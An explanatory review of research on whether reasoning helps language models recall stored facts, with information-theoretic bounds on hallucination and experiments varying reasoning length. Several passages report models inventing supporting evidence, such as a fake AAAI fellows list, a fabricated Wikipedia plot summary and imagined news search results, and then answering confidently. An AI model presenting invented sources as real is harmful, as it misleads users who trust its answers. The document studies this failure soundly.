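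That would be a kind of derivation, which is the main alternative to Calderon and colleagues' explanation. They argue that single-hop facts don't need to be derived, so recall is the more natural account. But their example of Oasis and the Boardwalk shows that a model can sometimes infer a single-hop fact. They also concede that derivation would produce some of the same contrast. A model that hasn't stored a fact often hasn't stored related facts either, so it has less to reason from. Their results are stronger evidence that reasoning depends on what the model has stored than they are for any particular account of how it gets from there to the answer.

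The first-token cue that Sok and colleagues tested works on many of the same questions as chain of thought. It corrected about 60% of the errors that at least one of 16 chains of thought also corrected, but only 27–34% of the others. Answers that are easy to guess probably contribute to this overlap, but we would also expect it if both methods help the model recall stored facts.

### Better recall or more varied answers?

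Reasoning could also raise scores by making answers more varied. Each trace takes a somewhat different route, so eight traces may produce a wider range of answers than eight direct replies, and at least one is then more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that gets a question about the first Oasis gig wrong in all eight direct answers but right in two of eight with reasoning, which means it is still wrong most of the time.

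Greater variety can turn no correct answers into a few, but it can't make a model give the same correct answer almost every time, so Calderon and colleagues measured consistency. For each question, they used the share of correct answers among the eight samples to estimate the chance that a new set of eight would contain at least a given number of correct answers. If five of the eight were correct, for example, each new answer would have a 5/8 chance of being right. The chance of getting at least four right would be about 86%, but the chance of getting at least seven right would be only about 14%. The question would count as one the model gets right at least half the time, but not as one it gets right at least seven times out of eight. They then compared models with and without reasoning at every level of strictness.

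Reasoning helped every model at the lenient end. At the strict end, the models trained to reason still did better with reasoning than without it, so they gave correct answers more consistently, which greater variety cannot explain. GPT-4.1 also became modestly more consistent.

Prompting three of the Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, to reason had the opposite effect. They got more questions right at least once in eight attempts, but fewer right nearly every time. For these models, reasoning does seem mainly to make answers more varied. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may need training in reasoning before it can use reasoning to recall facts reliably. The comparison can't settle this, because the models also differ in size and many other ways. Still, it is a reason not to expect that adding "think step by step" to a prompt will give a small chat model the benefits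 of a thinking mode.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

The facts that a model recalls while reasoning can be hallucinated, and may then lead it to a false answer or give it invented support for one. To see how often this matters, Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 traces per question. They gave each fact separately to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search, and discarded traces that contained either no facts or facts that the search could not confirm or refute.

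On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A manual review of 20 facts found no mistakes by the model that checked them. However, that model was instructed to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the "false" facts may be true but obscure.

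Hard questions probably account for part of the gap, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten flawed traces, excluding those the model always or never answered correctly. They then plotted each question's success rate on flawed traces against its success rate on clean ones and fitted a line across the questions. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

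If those lines pass close to zero, then on a question that clean traces get right 80% of the time, flawed traces are right a little under 70% of the time. The difference is much larger in the pooled figures, particularly for EntityQuestions, where flawed traces succeeded less than half as often as clean ones. Even the smaller difference may be an overestimate, because some of the rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean-trace rates would flatten the line somewhat even if false facts did no harm. The comparison also can't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since both could result from the same unlucky start to a trace.

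Gekhman and colleagues then simulated what would happen if one kept only the better traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last row depends on web search, so it does not show what a model can correct without new information. Anyone who can search the web to check each fact in a trace could often look up the answer instead. The middle row requires only a way to tell whether a trace contains facts, which needs no search. It accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and half on EntityQuestions.

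### Training a model to recall better

Developers mostly train thinking modes on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether this training also teaches models to recall stored facts well. They tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches).

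GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning and 60.1% when they let it reason as usual. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised its score further, to 61.2%. The average gain from the phrase across models and tests was only 0.8 points. On mathematics problems, the phrase slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models and raised the score of the fourth, GPT-5.2, by 1.2 points. Ma and Hewitt take the lower scores as a sign that the models already reason about as well as they can on mathematics but not when recalling facts.

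Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries questions repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained it only on TriviaQA and rewarded only the final answer and its format. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points, to 70.0%, on new TriviaQA questions and by 4.2 points on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which is within the range of chance. SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts, and a 20-billion-parameter model has probably not stored most of them.

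Training did not visibly improve the reasoning. Its average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote the stories collected as *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model before training considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". After training, its entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." When asked which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, which is correct. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, even if it doesn't look like an argument.

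*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of seven to eight billion weights to give short answers directly, without reasoning first. The test questions excluded any about facts that appeared in this training. Accuracy still rose by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over models and tests. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions. Prompting the models to reason step by step, without this training, helped less and did so less consistently.

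The training seems to have made stored answers easier to reach. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Where the correct answer had come up 9–16 times but was not the model's first choice, training made it the first choice in about 52% of cases. Where it had never come up, training made it the first choice in 6–13% of cases. When the researchers sampled 256 answers per question, the untrained models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained models. On SimpleQA, where the models scored 4–5% before training, the training produced no meaningful gain.

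Both kinds of training change the weights, so they do more than give the same model extra computation. But their results support the view that many wrong answers concern facts the model has already stored. They also suggest that written reasoning is only one way to reach those facts, and that a model with better direct recall would need less written reasoning.

### Reasoning about information in the prompt

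Sometimes the model has nothing to recall, because the prompt contains all the information it needs. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with simulated worlds in which a program determines every correct answer. In one set of 839 questions, the model reads text descriptions of rooms on a grid, with objects, doors, fires and floods. Some questions test whether it read the description correctly, for instance by asking for the colour of a ball at a certain position. Others are about cause and effect, such as which floor tiles will still be passable after the water rises for several more steps.

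The table shows how often three models answered wrongly with reasoning off and with reasoning at medium effort.

| Model | Misreadings, off | Misreadings, on | Causal errors, off | Causal errors, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 24.5% | 25.3% |

With reasoning, both Claude models made fewer than half as many misreadings but more causal errors. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's causal errors rose further, to 27.1%. GPT-5.5 rarely misread anything even without reasoning, and its causal errors hardly changed at any effort level.

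Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a reading question by rereading the text, whereas a question about effects requires it to imagine a series of future states, and a longer text gives it more chances to invent one. They did not test this explanation. On the six hardest causal levels, the two Claude models did slightly better on average with reasoning than without it. The increase in errors must therefore come mostly from the three easier levels, where reasoning may have led the models away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

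The increase did not appear in the other two worlds. In chess positions, where causal questions are about what would follow from a given move, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's causal error rate from 43% to 1% but helped the Claude models only a little. In records of command-line sessions, GPT-5.5's causal error rate fell from 6.6% to 0.9% at medium effort, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 10.4% to 4.7% at maximum effort.

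## Why more computation cannot supply a missing fact

Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning recovers many of the facts a model has stored but few of those it has not. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a mathematical reason why reasoning helps so little with missing facts. Test-time scaling means using more computation for each answer, through longer reasoning or more samples. Their proof implies that if a model's weights contain no information about an answer, neither longer reasoning nor more samples can make the model more accurate than a blind guess.

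### The assumptions behind the proof

The question has to ask for an *arbitrary fact*, one that can't be inferred from the question itself. Zhao and colleagues use Kalai and colleagues' definition, in which each question has a finite list of possible answers, each answer is equally likely to be correct, and the correct answers to different questions are independent. Birthdays come close to meeting this definition. Nothing in the name "Adam Kalai" suggests a birthday in autumn, and learning a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out his.

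Kalai's birthday is a fixed date, but the possible dates are equally likely to someone who has read the question and has no evidence about the answer.

The model also has to stay fixed while it answers, with no access to outside sources. Within those limits, the method may send the model any number of prompts, choose each prompt based on earlier replies, look up the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers, and combine the results by any rule. This covers a long chain of thought, a vote over 1,000 samples, and the search in which Sok and colleagues had a model try 36 possible first characters for each answer. It does not cover their other cue, the true first token of the answer, because that had to come from someone who already knew the answer.

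### Measuring information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about an answer A, called its entropy, is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a and p(a) is the probability of each. If there are m equally likely answers, this comes to log₂ m. That is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one when each reply halves the list. A birthday that could be any of 365 days has an entropy of about 8.5 bits.

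Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If H(A | X) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after someone learns X, then

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

An unknown birthday has about 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Learning the month leaves 28 to 31 possible days, or about 4.9 bits, so the month carries about 3.6 bits of information about the birthday. The full date carries all 8.5 bits, and an unrelated fact, such as the person's phone number, carries none.

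### The ceiling on information

Let c be the question, A its correct answer and M the trained model. Let T be the transcript, meaning every prompt the method sends and every reply it gets, and let R be the final answer. Zhao and colleagues show that

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where "| c" means that everyone already has the question. The final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the transcript does, and the transcript can't carry more than the model does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem by which processing data can lose information about something but never add any.

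In the proof, the method picks each prompt using only the transcript so far, and the model draws each reply from probabilities that its weights determine. Neither step uses the correct answer. If Kalai had different birthdays in two possible worlds but training produced identical weights in both, the model would give every possible reply with the same probability in each world. Nobody could tell from its replies which world they were in, however long they questioned it.

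The ceiling does not depend on the number of prompts or the length of the reasoning. If the training data held no evidence about Kalai's birthday, the ceiling is zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, and 300 more attempts would show which dates the model produces most often but provide no evidence about when Kalai was born.

### From bits to errors

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts this ceiling into a minimum error rate. If the m possible answers are equally likely, then

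P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m

The left-hand side is the probability that the final answer is not the correct one, with an abstention counting as an error.

Someone who sees the final answer and wants to determine the truth can first ask whether the answer is right, which gives at most one bit. They need more information only if it is wrong, and then at most log₂ m bits. Their remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + (error rate) · log₂ m. But the data-processing inequality implies that at least log₂ m − I(A; M | c) bits of uncertainty remain. Both bounds can hold only if the error rate is high enough, and rearranging them gives the formula.

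*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the same inequality to questions that combine several facts. Here too, a model that extracts fewer bits than the answer requires must be wrong some of the time.

For a birthday, log₂ m is about 8.5. The table compares the bound with the error rate of the best possible guess for models that have learned different amounts about the date.

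| What the model has learned | Information | Minimum error from the bound | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 88% | 99.7% |
| The month | 3.6 bits | 46% | 96.7% |
| That it is one of seven dates | 5.7 bits | 21% | 85.7% |
| That it is one of two dates | 7.5 bits | 0% | 50% |

The bound holds in every row, but it is loose. In the top row, this is because the proof rounds the information gained from learning whether the answer is right up to a full bit. Someone who already expects a wrong answer 99.7% of the time gains only about 0.03 bits from learning this. Using the exact figure, and counting 364 wrong dates instead of 365, raises the bound to 99.7%.

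That correction hardly changes the second row. The problem there is that the bound depends on how many bits the model has, not on what they describe. A model that has learned only the month has 3.6 bits about each birthday and can almost never name the day. Another model might also have 3.6 bits about each birthday, but name the right day 54% of the time and a random wrong day the other 46%. The bound has to hold for both models.

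The bound is weakest when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, log₂ m is 1, so the lower bound on error is zero, although a model with no information would be wrong half the time. In simple cases, it is easier to work out the best guess directly. Fano's inequality is useful because it applies to any mixture of partial knowledge, including mixtures too complicated to calculate directly.

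### How well real questions fit

Few real questions are perfectly arbitrary. A surname hints at a nationality, and an award to a living scientist probably dates from the past few decades. Zhao and colleagues allow for such clues by replacing log₂ m in part of the formula with the actual entropy of the answer:

P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ (H(A | c) − I(A; M | c) − 1) / log₂ m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all women named Noëlle have their birthday on 25 December and the others are spread evenly over the rest of the year. Knowing the name then lowers the entropy of the birthday from 8.5 bits to 5.3 and the lower bound on the error rate from 88% to 50%. A model that had never come across a particular Noëlle could be right half the time with a single guess of 25 December, but thinking for longer would not bring its error below 50%.

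Rare facts can also leave partial traces in the weights. A single obituary might make the right date slightly more likely than the others, but not likely enough for the model to state it reliably. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 2% and each of the other 364 dates about 0.27%. In 1,000 samples, the right date would come up about 20 times and any other date rarely more than ten, so choosing the most common answer would nearly always give the right date. The theorem still holds, because the information was already in the weights and each sample reveals a little more of it.

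Real models produce some wrong answers more often than others. If the same model gave 1 January a probability of 5%, that date would be the most common answer in almost every large set of samples. However, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues examined models' internal activity and found partial traces of facts.

Other facts are absent from the training data but can be derived from background knowledge that is there. One of Zhao and colleagues' test questions asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten, if she had been born three years earlier. Perhaps no text ever discussed this, but Diana's birth year and the dates of British prime ministers are easy to find in training data. With a reasoning budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro only moved her birth to 1958 and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also added ten years to reach 1968 and correctly answered Harold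 Wilson.

The theorem does not rule out gains of this kind, because the weights contain enough information to determine the answer. It applies fully only to facts that a model has not stored and cannot work out.

### A limit on accuracy, not on hallucination

A model with no information about anyone's birthday can still avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" every time. Its accuracy and hallucination rate are then both zero. Fano's inequality does not distinguish this model from one that invents a date for everyone, because abstentions count as errors in the inequality.

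To bring abstention in, Zhao and colleagues split the hallucination rate, here wrong answers out of all questions, into two factors:

hallucination rate = answer rate × share of those answers that are wrong

The bound then becomes

hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m

With no information about a birthday, the last term is about 12%. A model that answers every such question must hallucinate on at least 88% of them, and one that answers half of them on at least 38%. For a model that answers only one in ten, the formula gives a negative number and so no limit at all. (In reality nearly all of its answers would be wrong, so its rate would be just under 10%.)

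Two models can therefore be about equally accurate and hallucinate at very different rates, as gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini did on SimpleQA.

More computation could help a model decide when to abstain. It cannot add information about Kalai's birthday, but the model's outputs can provide evidence of whether the model has stored the date. Three samples with three different dates are a good sign that the model is guessing.

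The theorem does not determine whether longer reasoning makes a model more or less likely to answer. That depends on the model's training. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found changes in both directions.

### How many facts are missing?

The proof covers one question at a time and doesn't indicate how common missing facts are. An older line of work estimates how common they are for models fresh from the first stage of training, in which they only learn to predict text. It starts from Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has left out.

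Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once. If we removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining data contained nothing about that person's birthday. The next birthday mentioned outside the data therefore has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to someone whose birthday is not in the data.

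Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to show that a model that predicts text well must hallucinate arbitrary facts at close to that rate, even if its training data contain no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can abstain. They call the share of training examples that concern a fact seen exactly once the singleton rate, s. With a probability of at least 99%,

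error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, δ is zero and there are 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the third term grows to about 12 percentage points and the lower bound on the error rate drops to 8%.

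The unavoidable errors concern facts that the model never saw. The bound uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many unseen facts there are, so it would still hold even if the model memorised every fact it had seen once.

A well-calibrated model at this early stage reproduces the frequencies of its training text. If a date usually follows "was born on" in that text, the model will usually supply a date too, even for people it has no information about. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in the original text. This makes δ large, so the bound no longer implies that the model must hallucinate. An extreme example from Kalai and colleagues is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

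The singleton rate sets a minimum for hallucination only in models that imitate the frequencies of their training text, so developers can avoid this limit by training a model to abstain. Such training does not remove the limit set by the data-processing inequality, which caps the accuracy of any fixed model regardless of how it was trained.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data was 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once in training (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements ended below the singleton rate, but calibration also worsened, which lowers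 the bound.

They also repeated some training examples to make the models overconfident about facts they had learned well. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. They tested eight setups, including fine-tuned language models, and the reduction was statistically significant in six. This fits the theory, in which certain kinds of poor calibration allow fewer hallucinations.

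*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that, given the bound, simple counts over a well-calibrated model's training data are enough to estimate how much it will hallucinate.

The singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, though, and many errors have other causes. Kalai and colleagues contrast the capitals of countries with references to books and articles, both of which tend to appear repeatedly in training data. Models rarely get capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest, but they have been notorious for inventing references, even though real ones appear on authors' web pages, in library catalogues and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. Some of these errors could equally be recall failures, which more computation might correct.

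### Information-limited and compute-limited questions

Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information to answer it but fails to extract or use that information. They call it information-limited if the model has too little information to answer it. Extra computation can help with the first kind but, by their theorem, can help very little with the second.

A model's ability to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK is limited by computation. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-V3 got the count wrong when it had to answer at once, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, reliably gets it right by spelling the word out. They also mention encrypted messages, where the text can fully determine the answer even though no feasible amount of computation would recover it.

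The same model can be limited by computation on some questions and by missing information on others. Turning on thinking mode roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy on FRAMES, a set of questions that often combine several facts, from 8.3% to 17.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure single facts, its accuracy went from 3.8% to 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not stored enough of the SimpleQA answers. GPT-5, a much larger model, improved from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low. Whether a question is information-limited therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

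A search engine raises the limit by adding an outside source, O. The limit goes from I(A; M | c) to I(A; (M, O) | c), the information in the model and the source together. To see this in practice, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find even with a search engine. One question describes a 2023 article about allegory in a 1980s animated film, adds that someone with the same name as the article's author won a certain architecture medal, and asks for the film's title.

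With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. The model answered slightly more questions, about 61% compared with 58%, so the drop in hallucinations did not come from abstaining more. Among the questions it answered, the share it got wrong fell from about 29% to 13%.

A model with a search tool can use extra computation to run more searches, which brings in new information, or to reason better about the pages it has already found, and this part of the experiment doesn't separate the two. Giving the model the same pages every time and varying only the reasoning would be a better test of the compute-limited case.

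Without search, GPT-5 mini used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, and its accuracy did not change. The theorem predicts this result if the model lacked the facts. But the result would look the same if the model had stored some of them and reasoning failed to recall them, and nobody can measure I(A; M | c) directly for a question like this to tell which happened. Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests come closer by checking separately whether a model can complete the original text, but Zhao and colleagues did not run such a check. Missing facts are probably the main cause because the questions are so obscure.

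Hallucinations in the runs without search rose by more than 10 percentage points. Since accuracy stayed the same, the extra wrong answers replaced abstentions.

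## What longer reasoning does when the fact is missing

When GPT-5 mini reasoned longer without a search engine, it gave more wrong answers but no more correct ones. The information bound explains why its accuracy didn't rise. It doesn't explain why the model abstained less, since longer reasoning could equally have shown the model that it lacked the fact. The text of the reasoning gives some idea of why it answered instead.

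### How a guess becomes an answer

A model that lacks a fact still has to produce a next token. After words like "he became a fellow in", the likely tokens are years, so the model writes one. It then computes everything that follows from text that includes that year, and nothing marks the year as a guess unless the model also wrote a word like "maybe". Sentences that agree with the year become more probable than sentences that contradict it. Any supporting detail the model adds, such as a list on which the year appears, also becomes part of the text. A passage that contains a year, a source and a quotation from the source usually continues with a firm conclusion, whether or not the source exists.

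Chat models in 2023 often answered first and explained afterwards. When the answer was wrong, they could make further false claims to justify it, which researchers that year called snowballing. For example, a model asked whether 10,007 is prime might wrongly say "No" and then claim that the number equals 7 × 1,429. Asked for 7 × 1,429 in a new conversation, the same model may correctly answer 10,003. The researchers found that models could often recognise their own false claims in this way, when the earlier answer was no longer in the text. Reasoning before answering is a good way to prevent such errors, because the model has not yet committed to an answer. But if the model lacks the fact it needs, its reasoning also has to start from a guess.

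Zhao and colleagues give an example from gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model. The SimpleQA question was what year the Toronto computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The correct answer is 1993. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if sure and otherwise say "I don't know".

At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and abstained. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004 before it came to 2005. It then wrote, in this order:

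1. that AAAI had recognised Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005";
2. that it recalled reading a sentence to that effect;
3. that his CV might list "Fellow of AAAI (2005)";
4. that the list of fellows on AAAI's website included him under 2005;
5. the wording of his entry on that list, with his university and country;
6. that it was "fairly sure".

The model answered 2005. It had no access to a CV or a website, so all this evidence came from the same weights as the original guess. It repeatedly expressed doubt, and even noted that 2005 would be counted as a wrong answer if it was incorrect. But it could only check by writing more text, and each check produced another detail in favour of 2005. An earlier invented claim was just as harmful. Near the start, the model wrote that AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001, and it never considered a year before that.

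In a second example, one wrong date misdirected the model's reasoning. The question asked for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2*. The model dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 and therefore looked for a game from 2014. At low effort, its reasoning became confused and it abstained. At high effort, it settled on *Borderlands: The Pre-Sequel*, argued at length for a villain called "The Ark", and supported this with an invented plot summary that it attributed to Wikipedia. In both runs, it correctly dated *Borderlands 2* to 2012, but its wrong date for *Wonderlands* kept it from identifying *Borderlands 2* as the earlier game.

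Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, after the human habit of looking for support for what one already believes. To measure it, they found where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%.

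Counted in tokens, the model reaches the wrong answer later at high effort. Its high-effort reasoning on SimpleQA is more than eight times as long, so 17% of the way through it is roughly three times as many tokens as 46% of the way through the shorter reasoning. The text after the wrong answer first appears grows even more, to about 12 times the length. The wrong answer recurs in that later text, often along with invented details. The measurement covers only wrong answers, though, and a right answer probably recurs too in the reasoning that leads to it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the repetition is bias and how much is normal in long reasoning.

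### Giving 14 models longer to think

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured how longer reasoning affected final answers. They tested 14 reasoning models, without search tools, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, all 824 from FRAMES and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble search engine queries ("highest hockey stadium in india").

The researchers used three methods to make models reason for longer. For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, they used the effort setting. For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they set a budget of between 256 and 4,096 reasoning tokens. For the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, they used a cruder method, adding the word "Wait" to the model's text whenever it was about to stop reasoning and letting it continue, up to 12 times.

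For most models, accuracy hardly changed. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and got no more questions right on any of the three sets. The share of wrong answers often did change:

| Model | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
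| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

These are shares of all questions, so abstentions can lower them. To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers at a lower and a higher level of reasoning and picked out the questions on which it hallucinated at only one of them. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, and the other 5% replaced correct answers.

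When longer reasoning reduced hallucination, it was mostly because the models declined to answer. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question, it had switched to "I don't know" in 93.1% of cases and to the right answer in only 6.9%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% were abstentions. Longer reasoning made some models answer more and others answer less, but neither group recovered many facts. Zhao and colleagues don't establish why the models differ. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to check.

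The one clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES. When its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared became right answers. FRAMES questions need several steps, and at 256 tokens the model often ran out of tokens before it finished them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors also increase partly because smaller token budgets cut some runs off before they can give a wrong answer. One SimpleQA question asks what bond Jeffrey Epstein posted at the Palm Beach County jail on 27 July 2006. With 256 tokens, the model planned a search it could not perform, reached its limit and abstained. With 512, it went on to describe made-up search results, in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million, and it answered $2,000,000. The bond was $3,000. The shorter run avoided this error only because it ran out of tokens before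 it could invent any evidence.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the length of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode gave wrong answers to 30% of SimpleQA questions under the standard prompt, which told models to answer only when they were sure. Without that instruction, it gave wrong answers to more than 90%, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on more than 70%. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower any of these rates. The main experiment omitted the instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them abstain on more than 80% of questions. GPT-5 mini's 15-point rise might have been smaller with the instruction.

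Whether the extra attempts are worth it depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, calculated as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

where c is the number of right answers, i the number of wrong ones and n the number of abstentions. In this formula an abstention weighs half as much as an error. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, which makes the extra effort look harmless. But for F to stay level while wrong answers rise by 9 points, right answers need to rise by only about 3. On a test that subtracts a point for each error, GPT-5 would have lost about 6 points.

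### Switching reasoning on

Those results compare less reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues also tested each of six models with reasoning off, or as close to off as the model allows, and with a modest amount of reasoning. The table gives the share of SimpleQA questions each model answered and the share of those answers that were wrong, both calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Answered, off | Answered, on | Answers wrong, off | Answers wrong, on |
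|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 56% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 63% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 72% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 33% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% | 37% | 92% | 91% |

GPT-5 benefited most from reasoning. It answered more questions, and its answers became much more reliable, as one would expect if reasoning helped it recall stored facts. The two Qwen models also hallucinated far less with reasoning on (Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 77% to 30% of all questions), but almost entirely because they answered far fewer questions. When they answered, they were still wrong about nine times out of ten.

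Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 instead answered more questions, with about the same reliability. This raised Flash's right answers by nearly 10 points and its wrong answers by 19 points.

Whether more reasoning reduces hallucination can depend on which effort levels are compared, even for the same model. GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to 82% of the SimpleQA questions with minimal reasoning, 41% at low effort, and more than 55% at high effort. High effort therefore produced fewer wrong answers than minimal reasoning but more than low effort. GPT-5 followed the same pattern with smaller changes, going from 24.5% to 14.9% and back to about 24%, although at high effort it also gave about twice as many right answers as it did with minimal reasoning.

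Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of reasoning may be enough to retrieve a fact the model has stored. If so, the questions still unresolved after a few hundred tokens are increasingly ones the model has no answer to, and further reasoning mostly gives it more chances to make one up.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

In 2025, some researchers disagreed about whether models trained to reason hallucinate more than ordinary ones. OpenAI found that o3 made more false claims about people than o1. DeepSeek reported that training its R1 model to reason improved its score on SimpleQA. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to explain the discrepancy.

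The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI compared o3 with o1, itself a reasoning model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. o3 was also more accurate than o1, and DeepSeek's SimpleQA score counts only right answers, so both companies could have seen right and wrong answers increase together.

Comparing differently trained models is also different from testing what happens when reasoning is switched on or extended, because training changes the weights. It can alter which facts the model recalls, how readily it abstains and how well it reasons. Yao and colleagues looked at three ways to train a reasoning model. The first is to fine-tune it on long worked examples of reasoning, often written by a stronger model. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers to problems a program can check. The third uses both, starting with the examples,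 which is how DeepSeek built R1.

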